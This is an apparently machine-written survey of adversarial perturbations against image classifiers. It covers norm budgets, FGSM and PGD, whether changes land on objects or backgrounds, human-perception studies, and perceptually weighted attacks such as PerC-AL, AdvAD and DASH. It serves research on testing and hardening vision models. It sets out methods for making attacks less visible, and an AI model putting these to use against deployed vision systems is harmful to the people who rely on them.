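# Controlling how large adversarial image perturbations are, where they fall and how they are spread

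## The per-pixel limit and what it leaves free, 2013–2017

An adversarial perturbation is a small change to an image, computed to make a computer-vision model make a mistake. A digital image is a list of numbers, one for each colour channel of each pixel, which researchers usually scale to between 0 and 1. If x is the clean image and δ is the list of changes, the adversarial image is x + δ. The two images normally look alike to a person, but the model may mistake a panda for a gibbon. Researchers use these attacks to test how reliable a model is. They also train models on adversarial images so that the models learn to resist them, which is called adversarial training.

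Most attacks keep δ small by setting one limit on how much any single value may change. This limit leaves open which pixels change and how the total change is divided among them. Since 2015, researchers have tried to control both, partly to make attacks stronger and partly to make the changes harder to see.

### The first attacks

Work on adversarial examples for deep networks began with Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013), in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*. They looked for the shortest change that makes a classifier f give a chosen wrong label l:

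$$\min_{\delta} \lVert \delta \rVert_2 \quad \text{subject to} \quad f(x+\delta)=l, \quad x+\delta \in [0,1]^n$$

The exact problem is hard, so they approximated it with a general-purpose optimiser and found an adversarial example for every image they tried. On MNIST's handwritten digits, changes averaging about 0.06 per pixel reduced a small network's accuracy to zero. Random noise with a standard deviation of 1 made the digits hardly readable, but the network still classified about half of them correctly.

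That is a white-box attack, in which the attacker has the model's parameters and can compute the gradient of its loss (its error score) with respect to every input value. A black-box attacker can only submit images and read the outputs. Moon, An and Song (2019) estimate in *Parsimonious Black-Box Adversarial Attacks via Efficient Combinatorial Optimization* that using these outputs to estimate the gradient one value at a time takes roughly half a million queries for a moderately sized image. A transfer attack avoids most of these queries because the attacker computes the perturbation on a substitute model and then tries it on the target. Szegedy and colleagues found that perturbations made for one small network caused 20.3% errors in another, while somewhat larger random noise caused none.

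Attacks also differ in their goal. An untargeted attack succeeds with any wrong label, so it raises the loss on the true one. A targeted attack succeeds only with one chosen wrong label, so it lowers the loss on that label. On ImageNet, a photograph collection with 1,000 classes, an untargeted attack may only change the label from one breed of sled dog to another. *Adversarial examples in the physical world* (Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio, 2016) therefore targeted the class to which the model gave the lowest probability, which could change the label from a dog to an aeroplane.

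### Four ways to measure a perturbation

An attack needs a definition of "small", and the usual ones are norms. For p ≥ 1 the general formula is

$$\lVert \delta \rVert_p = \Big(\sum_{i=1}^{n} \lvert \delta_i \rvert^p\Big)^{1/p}$$

and ℓ∞ is its limit as p grows. The ℓ0 "norm" is really a count, though everyone uses the name. A colour image of 224 × 224 pixels, a common input size for classifiers, shows how far the four measures can come apart. It has 224 × 224 × 3 = 150,528 values. Suppose that the budget ε, the largest norm a perturbation may have, is 8/255 in ℓ∞, or eight of the 255 brightness steps in an ordinary image file.

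| Norm | Formula | One value changed by 8/255 | Every value changed by 8/255 |
|---|---|---|---|
| ℓ0 | number of $i$ with $\delta_i \neq 0$ | 1 | 150,528 |
| ℓ1 | $\sum_i \lvert\delta_i\rvert$ | 0.03 | 4,722 |
| ℓ2 | $\sqrt{\sum_i \delta_i^2}$ | 0.03 | 12.2 |
| ℓ∞ | $\max_i \lvert\delta_i\rvert$ | 0.03 | 0.03 |

Both perturbations use the whole ℓ∞ budget, although one is about 390 times as long as the other in the Euclidean sense. Carlini and Wagner (2016), in *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks*, described the ℓ∞ limit as a maximum for each pixel with "no limit on the number of pixels that are modified". (Their own ℓ0 counts pixels, so a pixel with three changed colour values counts once. Counts of values, as in the table, can be up to three times as high.)

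An object of 56 × 56 pixels covers one sixteenth of the image. If the attack changes every value by 8/255, 6.25% of the total absolute change falls on the object and 93.75% on the background. Moving the background's share onto the object would mean changing each of the object's values by 128/255, half the brightness range. The ℓ∞ limit forbids this, because leaving one pixel unchanged does not raise the limit on any other. An ℓ2 limit of 12.2 would allow a similar trade, with each of the object's values changed by 32/255 and the background left unchanged.

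Carlini and Wagner encountered a related problem when they tried to minimise ℓ∞ directly, because only the largest entry of δ affects the norm. If one change was 0.5 and another was just below it, the penalty reduced only the first. The second then became the largest, and the search oscillated between the two. To avoid this, they penalised every change above a threshold and lowered the threshold in stages.

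### From one gradient step to projected gradient descent

The standard ℓ∞ attack came from an argument about linear models in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy, 2014). A linear model multiplies each input value by a weight and adds up the products, so a perturbation δ changes its output by Σ wᵢδᵢ. If no δᵢ may exceed ε in absolute value, the output increases most when δᵢ is +ε wherever the weight is positive and −ε wherever it is negative, however small the weight. The increase is then εmn, where m is the average absolute weight and n is the number of input values, so it grows with image size even though ε stays the same. For the 224 × 224 image at ε = 8/255, the increase is 4,722 times the average absolute weight.

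Deep networks are not linear, but Goodfellow and colleagues argued that they behave linearly enough over short distances for the same trick to work. Putting the gradient of the loss J in place of the weights gives the fast gradient sign method (FGSM):

$$\delta = \epsilon \, \mathrm{sign}\big(\nabla_x J(\theta, x, y)\big)$$

Here θ is the model's parameters and y is the true label. The attack needs one gradient computation. With ε = 0.25 on MNIST, it made a simple classifier misclassify 99.9% of the test digits.

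One long step assumes that the gradient stays the same all the way to the limit, which for a deep network it generally does not. Kurakin and colleagues took many short steps instead and clipped after each one. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, ran essentially the same procedure from random starting points, under its name from optimisation theory, projected gradient descent (PGD). An untargeted attack starts from a random δ with every value between −ε and +ε, and then repeats four operations:

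1. Compute the gradient of the loss at x + δ.
2. Keep only the sign of each entry, and move each value of δ by a fixed step α in that direction.
3. Clip δ: replace anything above +ε with +ε and anything below −ε with −ε.
4. Clip x + δ to the valid image range, 0 to 1 (or 0 to 255), so that the result is still an image.

For their main experiments on CIFAR-10, a dataset of 32 × 32 colour photographs, Mądry and colleagues used seven steps of size 2 with ε = 8, on the 0–255 scale. If a clean value of 100 starts at 103 after the random shift and its gradient stays positive, the steps raise it to 105, 107 and then 109. The attack cuts 109 back to 108, the highest value ε allows, and the value stays there. A clean value of 250 can rise only to 255, the top of the scale, which is three less than ε would allow.

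The third operation, the "projection" in the method's name, returns δ to the nearest permitted point. For ℓ∞ this means clipping each value independently. Projection under an ℓ2 limit shrinks the whole perturbation, so a large change in one place leaves less room for changes elsewhere.

Attacks with more steps fooled an adversarially trained CIFAR-10 network more often. It classified 87.3% of clean images correctly, 56.1% under FGSM, 50.0% under seven steps of PGD and 45.8% under twenty. When Mądry and colleagues computed the seven-step attack on an independently trained copy and transferred it to the original network, accuracy fell only to 64.2%.

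### Why the changes pile up at the limit

PGD tends to end with most values at exactly +ε or −ε, partly because of geometry. Moon and colleagues point out that each step amounts to maximising a linear function over a box, and that such a function has a maximum at a corner, where every value is at one limit or the other. The sign operation also makes values reach the limits faster, because it gives a value with a gradient of 0.0001 the same step as a value with a gradient of 1. In the CIFAR-10 setting, any value that keeps moving in the same direction therefore gets from zero to the limit in four steps.

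Yang, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Rethinking PGD Attack*, counted how many values were at the limit after each step, on CIFAR-10 with ε = 8/255. The share was 31.7% after one step, 74.5% after three and 86.9% after seven. When they used the raw gradient instead of its sign, only 59.1% were at the limit after seven steps, and a considerable number were still at zero. Other attacks in the family also push many values to the limit. For AutoAttack, a widely used combination of several attacks, Wang, Chang and colleagues (2025), in *GreedyPixel*, found 70.43% of the values at ±ε over 1,000 adversarial images.

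A sign step moves every value in the image up or down by the same amount, except where the gradient is exactly zero, so empty sky changes as much as the bird in front of it.

The raw-gradient result is consistent with a full budget making the attack strong, since the network kept 44.54% accuracy against it and 43.19% against ordinary PGD. But Yang and colleagues also built a version that was slightly stronger than PGD while leaving more of its budget unused. It keeps a running perturbation without clipping it and clips only the copy that goes into the model. This version put 70.6% of values at the limit, compared with PGD's 86.9%, and reduced accuracy to 42.88%. The 0.3-point gap is small, though it was 0.8 points on another network at ε = 16/255. The result suggests that the sign step discards some useful information about how much each value matters.

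### Why the field adopted this limit

Goodfellow and colleagues justified ℓ∞ by the precision of digital images. An 8-bit file discards any difference smaller than 1/255 of the range, so a classifier should not react to changes below that size, however many pixels they affect. This is a good argument for a very small ε, but it does not justify 8/255, a change that the file records. Larger budgets rely on looser judgements. Kurakin and colleagues stopped at 16/255 because people perceive such changes only as slight noise, if at all.

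Convenience probably counted for as much. The best step for a linearised model has a closed form, clipping takes one line of code, and Mądry and colleagues remark that the sign makes the step size simpler to choose. Their account of adversarial training also needs a fixed set of permitted perturbations, since training searches for parameters that keep the loss low on the worst member of that set:

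$$\min_\theta \; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\Big[\max_{\lVert\delta\rVert_\infty \le \epsilon} L(\theta, x+\delta, y)\Big]$$

A box around each image is about the simplest set there is, and with everyone using the same box, attacks and defences became comparable.

None of these researchers presented the norm as a model of human vision. Carlini and Wagner wrote that no distance metric measures perceptual similarity perfectly and that they used ℓ0, ℓ2 and ℓ∞ largely because earlier work had. Mądry and colleagues named better notions of similarity as a direction for future research. The convention has lasted. *Quadratic Upper Bound for Boosting Robustness* (2026), for example, defines an attack as a search inside a norm ball and presents PGD as the direct way to carry it out.

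### Is the position random?

A perturbation has a magnitude (how large the changes are), a position (which pixels change) and a distribution (how the total change is divided among those pixels). Li, Xu and colleagues (2023) use these terms in *Towards Generic and Controllable Attacks Against Object Detection* and write that image-level clipping controls only the maximum magnitude, leaving position and distribution "random".

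The first half of that is right, but "random" is misleading. After a few sign steps, the perturbation covers practically the whole image, and most changes are the same size. They differ mainly in sign, which follows the model's gradient. Szegedy and colleagues had called their perturbations "non-random" in 2013 for much the same reason.

Goodfellow and colleagues found that training on random signs barely protects a network against computed ones. They trained a network on images in which each pixel had moved by +ε or −ε at random. The network still misclassified 86.2% of FGSM images, compared with 89.4% for a network without such training, while adversarial training reduced the figure to 17.9%. Random noise raises the model's output at some pixels and lowers it at others, so on average the effects cancel.

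PGD can start from a random point, and the choice of point strongly affects the resulting pattern. When Mądry and colleagues restarted the attack from many random points around the same image, the resulting perturbations were at angles close to 90° to one another, and some pointed against the gradient of the clean image. Yet the final losses were nearly identical, and much higher than at a random point in the box. Many patterns therefore work about equally well, and the model's gradients lead to one of them depending on the starting point. It is more accurate to say that the attacker has not set the position or distribution of the perturbation than to call them random.

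An attack is controllable if the attacker can set the magnitude, position and distribution of the changes, and imperceptible if people do not notice them. An attack can have one property without the other. Carlini and Wagner could give an ImageNet photograph any chosen label by changing only the lowest bit of each pixel, which nobody can see, but their method had no setting for where the changes should fall. Kurakin and colleagues mention an attack on face recognition that controlled position but made a visible change, because it altered only the pixels of a pair of glasses frames and altered them a great deal. A small norm does not guarantee imperceptibility either. In *On the Suitability of Lp-norms for Creating and Preventing Adversarial Examples*, Sharif, Bauer and Reiter (2018) found in user studies that images within the usual limits can look like different objects.

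### Measures of success and visibility

Attack success rate is the share of attacked images on which the model errs in the intended way. Studies of defended models often report robust accuracy, the share of images that the model still classifies correctly under attack. Both measures depend on which images are included. A classifier with 80% accuracy misclassifies a fifth of its images without any attack, so in their ImageNet experiments Carlini and Wagner used only images that the model already classified correctly.

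Object detectors, which draw a labelled box around each object, need a different score. A predicted box counts as correct if its label is right and its overlap with the true box is at least half of the total area the two boxes cover. For each class, average precision summarises how well the detector finds the objects without adding false boxes. mAP50 is the mean of average precision over all classes, and a successful attack lowers it.

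The other four measures estimate how visible a change is. Peak signal-to-noise ratio (PSNR) is 10 log₁₀(1/MSE) decibels for values between 0 and 1, where MSE is the mean squared change, and a higher figure means a smaller change. In the 224 × 224 example it is 30.1 dB with every value changed and 81.8 dB with only one changed. PSNR depends only on the ℓ2 length and the number of values, so moving the same changes to other pixels does not affect it. The structural similarity index (SSIM) compares brightness, contrast and structure in small windows and reaches 1 for identical images. Unlike PSNR, it depends on where the changes fall, and noise on a smooth sky usually lowers it more than the same noise on grass.

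Learned perceptual image patch similarity (LPIPS) passes both images through a trained network and measures the distance between their internal activations, with weights fitted to human judgements. A lower score means the images are more alike. Because LPIPS uses a network, it can itself be attacked. *Attacking Perceptual Similarity Metrics* (2023) does so using PGD, with changes that are not visible in the example shown. Fréchet inception distance (FID) compares two sets of images, such as the clean ones and the attacked ones, by the statistics of their features in an Inception network. A low value means that the sets are similar overall, but a few images can still be badly damaged.

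## Where perturbations fall and what people notice, from 2015

From 2015, researchers began to test whether the position of a change in an image affects how much damage it does and how visible it is, first on classifiers and then on people. If position affected neither, leaving it to the model's gradients would matter little.

### On the object or on the background

Luo, Boix and colleagues (2015), in *Foveation-based Mechanisms Alleviate Adversarial Examples*, measured how much damage each part of a perturbation does. They used three classifiers (AlexNet, GoogLeNet and VGG) and ImageNet's 50,000 validation photographs, which come with hand-drawn boxes around the labelled objects. For each photograph they computed a perturbation over the whole image, either with L-BFGS, the optimiser that Szegedy and colleagues had used, or from the sign of the gradient. They then multiplied it by a mask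 that was 1 inside the box and 0 outside, which kept only the part on the object, and used the inverted mask to keep only the part on the background.

Accuracy fell about as far with only the object part of the perturbation as with the whole perturbation, but stayed about 40 points higher with only the background part. The gap was clear even for perturbations too small to see. Luo, Boix and colleagues suggested that a network responds almost linearly to small changes in regions where it recognises an object, and less predictably elsewhere. Many units in these networks output zero unless their input is positive. Units already active on the object pass small changes on, while inactive ones block them.

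Luo, Boix and colleagues masked parts of a perturbation that the attack had computed for the whole image, rather than computing one for the background alone. They raised the possibility that it was easier for the algorithms to work on the object, but their follow-up experiment tested a different question, whether the network was linear. So the result shows where ordinary perturbations do their damage, but not how much damage an attack could do if it could change only the background.

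A perturbation's exact position also matters. Cropping each attacked image to the object's box and enlarging the crop raised AlexNet's accuracy on the L-BFGS images from 0.5% to 78.0%, compared with 78.4% on clean, uncropped images (an answer counts as correct if the true label is among the model's top five). The crop kept the damaging part of the perturbation but shifted and stretched it, which weakens the perturbation much more than it impairs the network's ability to recognize objects. A new perturbation computed for the cropped image fooled the network again.

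In *Deflecting Adversarial Attacks with Pixel Deflection*, Prakash, Moran and colleagues (2018) made average maps of where six attacks, including FGSM, L-BFGS and Carlini and Wagner's, change images. They compared these with an average map of where the main object lies and concluded that most attacks search the whole image "without regard for the location of the image content", especially attacks that minimise an Lp norm with a large p.

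Both studies found that sign-based attacks spread their perturbations over the whole image. Their findings differ for L-BFGS, whose changes Luo, Boix and colleagues described as concentrated on the object. The difference may come from the averaging. An average over many photographs shows whether an attack changes the middle of the frame more, where objects tend to be, but not whether each perturbation falls on the object in its own image. The share of each perturbation that falls inside the box would be better evidence than either an average map or a few examples. A map of where changes fall also cannot show which of them matter, because even when an attack covers the image evenly, most of its effect can still come from the pixels on the object.

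Prakash and colleagues tested their observation indirectly by building a defence on it. The defence replaces some pixels with randomly chosen neighbours and then removes noise. In one version, a heat map of the likely object steers the replacements towards the background. Before noise removal, steering raised the share of attacked images that the classifier got right again from 73.5% to 74.6% for FGSM and from 93.1% to 95.2% for Carlini and Wagner's attack, but lowered it from 91.4% to 91.1% for DeepFool. These effects are small, and part of the gain may come from leaving the object's own pixels intact. Prakash and colleagues also note that removing the background altogether hurts some classes, such as aeroplanes, which classifiers partly recognise by the surrounding sky. This suggests that an attack on the background alone could sometimes succeed.

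### The same norm, different pictures

Position also affects what people see. Luo, Boix and colleagues looked through a few hundred attacked images to estimate when a perturbation becomes slightly visible. For sign perturbations, this happened when the average and largest changes were both about 15 brightness steps. For L-BFGS, the average was also about 15, but the largest change was about 100. An ℓ∞ budget that suits an evenly spread perturbation can therefore be far too strict for a concentrated one. The researchers made these rough estimates by eye and warned that the values depend heavily on the image and the network.

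Sharif and colleagues ran a proper experiment, with 399 participants whom they recruited online in the United States. Each participant labelled 25 small images by choosing one of ten categories, and rated their confidence from 1 to 5. Nobody compared two versions of a picture. Instead, each person saw images from one of three groups:

- clean images;
- ordinary adversarial images, made to fool a network but not people;
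- images made to mislead both people and the network, at the same norm or close to it.

If people who see the altered image name a different object from people who see the clean one, the two images cannot be perceptually similar.

The researchers ran a separate study for each of three norms. The percentages below are the shares of correct labels.

| Limit | Images | Participants | Clean | Ordinary adversarial | Made to mislead people |
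|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ℓ0, about 5% of pixels | MNIST digits | 201 | 95% | 97% | 3% |
| ℓ2 of 6 | CIFAR-10 photographs | 99 | 93% | 89% | 57% |
| ℓ∞ of 0.1 | CIFAR-10 photographs | 99 | 91% | 79% | 36% |

A member of the team edited 75 digit images by hand in a photo editor while watching the network's response. The edits changed 4.48% of the pixels on average, compared with 4.90% for the ordinary attack. A few well-placed strokes turn one digit into another, and the participants' majority answer was wrong for every edited image. Participants were still almost as confident about these images (4.19 out of 5) as about the clean ones (4.47).

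The ℓ2 study is the most directly relevant to how perturbations are spread. The researchers held every perturbation at a length of exactly 6, so the ordinary and the misleading images had the same PSNR, about 19.3 dB. The attack started from a high-SSIM version of the picture for the ordinary images and from a low-SSIM version for the misleading ones. Arranging the same amount of change differently reduced people's accuracy from 89% to 57% and their average confidence from 4.37 to 2.97.

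In the ℓ∞ study, even the ordinary attack lowered participants' accuracy by 12 points compared with clean images, a statistically significant drop, although the researchers had added a step after each PGD iteration to increase SSIM. In the ℓ2 study, the ordinary attack lowered accuracy by four points, which was not statistically significant.

Sharif and colleagues concluded that a small norm is neither necessary nor sufficient for two images to look alike. Their own results show that it is not sufficient. They based the claim that it is not necessary on earlier work with rotated and shifted images. A slightly rotated photograph of a horse still looks like the same horse, but nearly every pixel value changes. In two such examples, at least 3,010 of the 3,072 values had changed, and the largest change was at least 0.87 on a scale from 0 to 1. An attack limited to a small norm would never find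 these images, and a defence trained only within that norm may fail against them.

The study allowed much larger perturbations than today's usual budgets, so it does not show that ordinary attacks are visible. Its ℓ∞ limit of 0.1 is 25.5 brightness steps, more than three times the common 8/255. A perturbation within 8/255 on a CIFAR-10 image can have an ℓ2 length of at most 1.74, far below the 6 used in the study. The limits were generous partly because both networks were adversarially trained models from Mądry and colleagues, which were hard to fool. Sharif and colleagues acknowledge that people might resist smaller perturbations, though the attacks might then fail on the networks too. The images were also only 28 or 32 pixels across, though participants also saw enlarged copies.

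Labelling is a lenient test of similarity, because a person can see that a photograph is covered in noise and still recognise the dog in it. The 97% for ordinary digit attacks therefore does not mean that people failed to notice the altered pixels. The researchers acknowledge this, and note that a security guard looking for tampering has a different task from someone naming an object. Their evidence is strongest where people gave wrong labels, because the perturbation had then changed what people took the picture to show.

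### Contrast masking and the local-variance weight

One response was to keep a limit on the total change but weight each change by how visible it is likely to be. This relies on contrast masking, which vision researchers had measured decades earlier. In contrast masking, a busy pattern hides a faint one laid over it, as gravel hides a grey speck that would stand out on a white wall.

Luo, Liu and colleagues (2018), in *Towards Imperceptible and Robust Adversarial Example Attacks against Neural Networks*, turned this into a distance. For each pixel they take the standard deviation (SD) of the values in a small square around it, usually the pixel and its eight neighbours. They call the inverse of the SD the pixel's sensitivity. The distance between the clean and the attacked image is the sum of all changes, each multiplied by the sensitivity at its pixel:

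$$\mathrm{SD}(x_i)=\sqrt{\frac{\sum_{k \in S_i}(x_k-\mu)^2}{n^2}}, \qquad D=\sum_i \frac{\lvert\delta_i\rvert}{\mathrm{SD}(x_i)}$$

Here S_i is the n × n square around pixel i, and μ is its mean. D is an ℓ1 norm with a weight on every pixel.

Two nine-pixel patches, both with a mean of 0.5, show what the weights do. The smooth patch, like part of a clear sky, has five pixels at 0.50, two at 0.49 and two at 0.51. The textured patch has five at 0.50, two at 0.20 and two at 0.80.

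| | Smooth patch | Textured patch |
|---|---|---|
| Standard deviation | 0.0067 | 0.2 |
| Sensitivity | 150 | 5 |
| Cost of changing the central pixel by 0.01 | 1.5 | 0.05 |
| Change that costs 1.5 | 0.01 | 0.3 |

One unit of the budget therefore buys thirty times as much change in the texture as in the sky.

The attack uses this budget greedily. In each round it computes, for every pixel, how much a small change would widen the gap between the probability of the target class and that of the strongest rival class. It divides this gain by the pixel's sensitivity, then changes the pixels with the highest results (20 in the experiments) by 0.01 each. This favours pixels where a change affects the model strongly but is likely to be hard to see. The attack repeats these steps until D reaches the chosen maximum or, in the visibility comparison, until the model gives the target label. For that comparison,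 Luo, Liu and colleagues set example images from MNIST and CIFAR-10 beside those from three older attacks and judged their own perturbations the least noticeable.

The formula does not limit how much any single pixel can change. In the example, a change of 240/255 in the texture counts as much as a change of 8/255 in the sky, but it would turn a nearly black pixel nearly white, and no texture hides that. The sensitivity also has no finite value in a perfectly flat patch, where the standard deviation is zero, and most of the black background in an MNIST image is perfectly flat. Finally, the formula does not distinguish edges from texture. If a clean edge runs through the square, with six pixels on one side and three on the other, and brightness rises by 0.42 across it, the standard deviation is again 0.2. The edge gets the same low sensitivity as the gravel, although specks along a roofline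 against the sky are easy to see.

Quan, Guo and Srivastava (2021), in *Towards Imperceptible Query-limited Adversarial Attacks with Perceptual Feature Fidelity Loss*, similarly found the local-variance map too easily disturbed by outliers, blur and background. They replaced it with a filter that measures how strongly brightness varies in any direction. Pixels where the filter's response is weak count as smooth. The others count as texture if the response is also strong at many neighbouring pixels, and as edge if it is strong at few. Each class has its own penalty, and the attack minimises the squared ℓ2 length of the perturbation weighted by these penalties.

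They applied this to an attacker who sees only the model's top label and has a limited number of queries. Perturbations stay large in this setting, so hiding them matters more. After 12,000 queries with one standard attack on ResNet-50, an ImageNet classifier, the weighted version had an SSIM of 0.83 and a PSNR of 29.6 dB, compared with 0.66 and 29.3 dB for the unweighted ℓ2 version. With a second attack, the weighted perturbation was larger (a PSNR of 25.1 dB against 27.0 dB), but its SSIM was still higher (0.80 against 0.55). Since the weighted perturbations were similar in size or larger, the improvement in SSIM came from how they were distributed.

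Other researchers adapted the visibility weights. Croce and Hein set each pixel's perturbation limit according to the variation around it. An attack called SAPF applied variance weights within a sparse perturbation. Attacks in frequency space set visibility limits on the coefficients of a cosine transform.

### Perceptual colour distance

Variance weights treat a colour image as three grey ones, but people are not equally sensitive to all colour changes. In *Towards Large yet Imperceptible Adversarial Image Perturbations with Perceptual Color Distance* (2020), Zhao, Liu and Larson measured the perturbation with the colour-difference formulas of the International Commission on Illumination. These formulas convert red, green and blue values into lightness, colourfulness and hue, and aim to give equal numbers to differences that look equally large. In the newer ones, a given step in colourfulness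 counts for less between two vivid colours than between two greys. An attack can therefore make larger RGB changes where the eye is less likely to register them. If ΔE is the colour difference at a pixel, the quantity that the attack tries to keep small, as the supplement to *DASH* gives it, is the sum over all pixels:

$$L_{\text{colour}}=\sum_{i,j}\big\lvert \Delta E_{ij}(x,\,x+\delta)\big\rvert$$

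The best-known version, PerC-AL, alternates between making the model err and reducing this sum. Li, He and colleagues (2025), in *AdvAD*, compared it with PGD and with their own attack on 1,000 ImageNet-style photographs. These are their untargeted results against an ordinary ResNet-50, for images of 224 × 224 pixels:

| Attack | Success rate | Largest change | ℓ2 length | PSNR | SSIM |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
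| PGD | 98.6% | 0.031 | 8.17 | 33.5 dB | 0.883 |
| PerC-AL | 98.8% | 0.131 | 2.05 | 46.4 dB | 0.989 |
| AdvAD | 99.7% | 0.010 | 1.06 | 51.8 dB | 0.998 |

PerC-AL's largest change was about 33 brightness steps, four times PGD's, but its total length was only a quarter of PGD's. It would break the usual ℓ∞ limit, yet it scores far higher than PGD on both quality measures. Its success varied greatly between models. It fooled Swin, a transformer-based image classifier, on 95.6% of images, but two other recent networks, ConvNeXt and VisionMamba, on only 10.3% and 6.5%. Li, He and colleagues ran all rival attacks at their default settings, so some tuning might have helped.

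### AdvAD: very small steps and no model of vision

AdvAD had the best scores in that comparison, although it optimises no perceptual measure. It borrows the arithmetic of diffusion models, which generate images by starting from random noise and removing it in many steps, with a trained network estimating the noise each time. AdvAD needs no such network, because the attacker adds the noise and so knows it exactly. Without further interference, the process would return the clean image. The attack bends it slightly:

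1. Draw an array of noise z and mix it with the clean image.
2. At step t, predict the final image x̂ₜ from the current mixture, and compute p, the probability that the attacked model gives to the true label y.
3. Adjust the noise in the direction that makes an error more likely:

$$z'_t = z-\sqrt{1-\alpha_t}\;\nabla \log\big(1-p(y \mid \hat{x}_t)\big)$$

4. Clip the adjusted noise to a small box around z. Li, He and colleagues prove that the right box keeps every value of the finished image within ε of the clean one.
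5. Remove some of the noise and go to the next step.

The schedule αₜ rises towards 1 as the process runs. If dₜ is the difference between z and the clipped noise at step t, the perturbation is the weighted sum

$$\delta=\sum_{t=1}^{T}\lambda_t d_t$$

with weights λₜ that also shrink towards the end. The gradient shrinks as p approaches zero, so the attack hardly pushes any further once it has fooled the model. It also keeps the size of each gradient entry, whereas PGD keeps only the sign. With ε = 8/255 and 1,000 steps, the largest change in an image averaged only 0.010, or about 2.6 brightness steps. Most of the budget remained unused.

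Across the four main models, AdvAD succeeded on 99.7% to 100% of images, with an average PSNR of 49.7 dB and an average SSIM of 0.997. Much of this performance seems to come from its small steps. Li, He and colleagues also tried PGD with a step size that shrinks on the same schedule. Against ResNet-50, this modified PGD succeeded on 99.0% of images with an ℓ2 length of 1.17, close to AdvAD's 99.7% and 1.06. AdvAD had a clearer advantage on VisionMamba, succeeding on 99.7% of images compared with 89.2% for the modified PGD at about the same PSNR. With only ten steps, AdvAD had a PSNR of 34.6 dB, and its perturbations were nearly as large as ordinary PGD's.

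Small perturbations transfer poorly. From ResNet-50 to another network, VGG-19, the ten-step version succeeded on 42.9% of images and the 1,000-step version on 15.1%.

A variant called AdvAD-X gives some direct evidence on how much position matters. It uses a mask, computed from the classifier, to weaken the changes in regions that contributed little to the classifier's decision, and it skips the adjustment at any step where the predicted image already fools the classifier. The mask alone reduced the perturbation's length from 0.97 to 0.89. Skipping alone reduced it to 0.34, and adding the mask to that made no difference to two decimal places. Nearly all of the reduction in this attack therefore came from skipping adjustments rather than from choosing where the changes fall. The variant works only if the attacker can feed unrounded pixel values directly into the classifier, because saving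 the image as an ordinary 8-bit file rounds most of these changes away.

Li, He and colleagues state in their conference checklist that their work on AdvAD involved no human subjects. Its perturbations are still quite likely to be hard to see because they are so small. On ResNet-50, their ℓ2 length corresponds to a typical change of about 0.7 of a brightness step per value.

### DASH: SSIM in the loss and in the results

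Nafi, Rahaman and colleagues (2025), in *DASH*, optimise a perceptual measure directly. Their method is a meta-attack, which combines existing attacks instead of computing a new kind of perturbation. It runs ten of them on the image, among them FGSM, PGD and Carlini and Wagner's, and takes a weighted average of the ten results and the unchanged input. The average then goes into a second stage, where the same attacks run again with different weights. The main version has three stages. The researchers learn the weights by minimising

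$$L = 1.3\, f_y(x+\delta) + 1.0\,\big(1-\mathrm{SSIM}(x,\,x+\delta)\big)$$

where f_y is the model's confidence in the true label. Training runs for 100 passes, and the same weights then serve for every image.

The targets were adversarially trained models, which are much harder to fool than those in AdvAD's main comparison. Nafi and colleagues also tested four treatments meant to clean an image before it reaches the classifier, including JPEG compression. The table shows results for one CIFAR-100 model. The second column gives the attack's average success across five cases, one with no treatment and one with each of the four treatments. Lower LPIPS and FID values are better.

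| Attack | Success, no treatment | Average success | SSIM | LPIPS | FID |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Carlini and Wagner | 100.0% | 84.1% | 0.944 | 0.0153 | 32.5 |
| AdvAD | 82.2% | 79.1% | 0.832 | 0.0288 | 45.7 |
| DASH | 100.0% | 99.8% | 0.944 | 0.0139 | 41.1 |

DASH's advantage over Carlini and Wagner's attack is that its adversarial images survive the treatments better. Nafi and colleagues attribute this to DASH's loss, which keeps lowering the true label's confidence after the model has misclassified the image, whereas Carlini and Wagner's stops. Carlini and Wagner's attack, which minimises plain ℓ2 length, is about as visible as DASH. Its SSIM is the same to three decimal places, its FID is better and its LPIPS is slightly worse. On ImageNet it had a higher SSIM, 0.978 against 0.965, but a lower average success rate, 85.0% against 97.0%. Including SSIM in DASH's loss therefore did not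 produce a higher SSIM than a well-tuned ℓ2 attack from 2016.

AdvAD's SSIM was above 0.99 on ordinary ImageNet models in its own paper, but 0.713 on an adversarially trained model in Nafi and colleagues' test. Robust models require larger changes, but that doesn't seem to explain the whole gap. A variant of FGSM with a budget of 7/255 had an SSIM of 0.914 on the same model, and AdvAD's default limit is only slightly higher, at 8/255. A difference in settings or image processing probably explains part of the gap, although Nafi and colleagues tried several configurations of each rival attack and reported the best. The comparison is therefore weak evidence that DASH is less visible than AdvAD.

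Neither the paper nor its supplement reports a test with people.

### Can an attack be judged by the score it optimises?

The formula for SSIM shows how strongly the measure favours noise in busy places. If an attack adds noise with variance s² to a patch with variance v, and the noise averages to zero and is unrelated to the pattern, the formula reduces to

$$\mathrm{SSIM}=\frac{2v+c}{2v+s^2+c}$$

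where c is a small constant, usually 0.0009. Noise of 8/255 gives an SSIM of 0.50 in the smooth patch from the earlier example and 0.99 in the textured one. Any attack that moves its changes into texture will therefore score better on SSIM, including attacks like that of Quan and colleagues that never compute it. Contrast masking suggests that people will usually agree about the direction. But the size of the bonus comes from the formula and its constant, and nobody has checked it against viewers for these perturbations.

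Optimising SSIM directly adds another problem, because an optimiser that can change every pixel can find images that score well but that people would not rate highly. SSIM earned its reputation by agreeing with people's ratings of image quality. Sharif and colleagues pasted one actor's face over another's in a photograph and got an SSIM of 0.95, while the original photograph with some uniform noise had only 0.87, although people would recognise the same person only in the noisy picture. In their ℓ∞ study, the steps that increased SSIM also did not prevent people from making more mistakes.

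DASH is less exposed to this problem than its loss suggests. It adjusts only 33 weights, 11 in each of three stages, and uses the same weights for all images, so it has little room to exploit quirks of the formula on a particular picture. The supplement tests a version with LPIPS in place of SSIM in the loss. Success hardly changed, but SSIM fell from 0.944 to 0.923. LPIPS also got slightly worse, rising from 0.0139 to 0.0155, although the attack was now optimized to reduce it. That result would be hard to explain if DASH were exploiting quirks of its measure. It also suggests that the choice of measure mattered less than the mix of attacks and the balance between success and quality.

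A good score on a measure that is not in the loss is better evidence, but such measures are not fully independent. LPIPS and SSIM both respond to local structure and can miss things that people see. Sharif and colleagues also warn that combining measures does not automatically fix their flaws. If two conditions each exclude some images that people cannot tell from the original, requiring both excludes all of those images.

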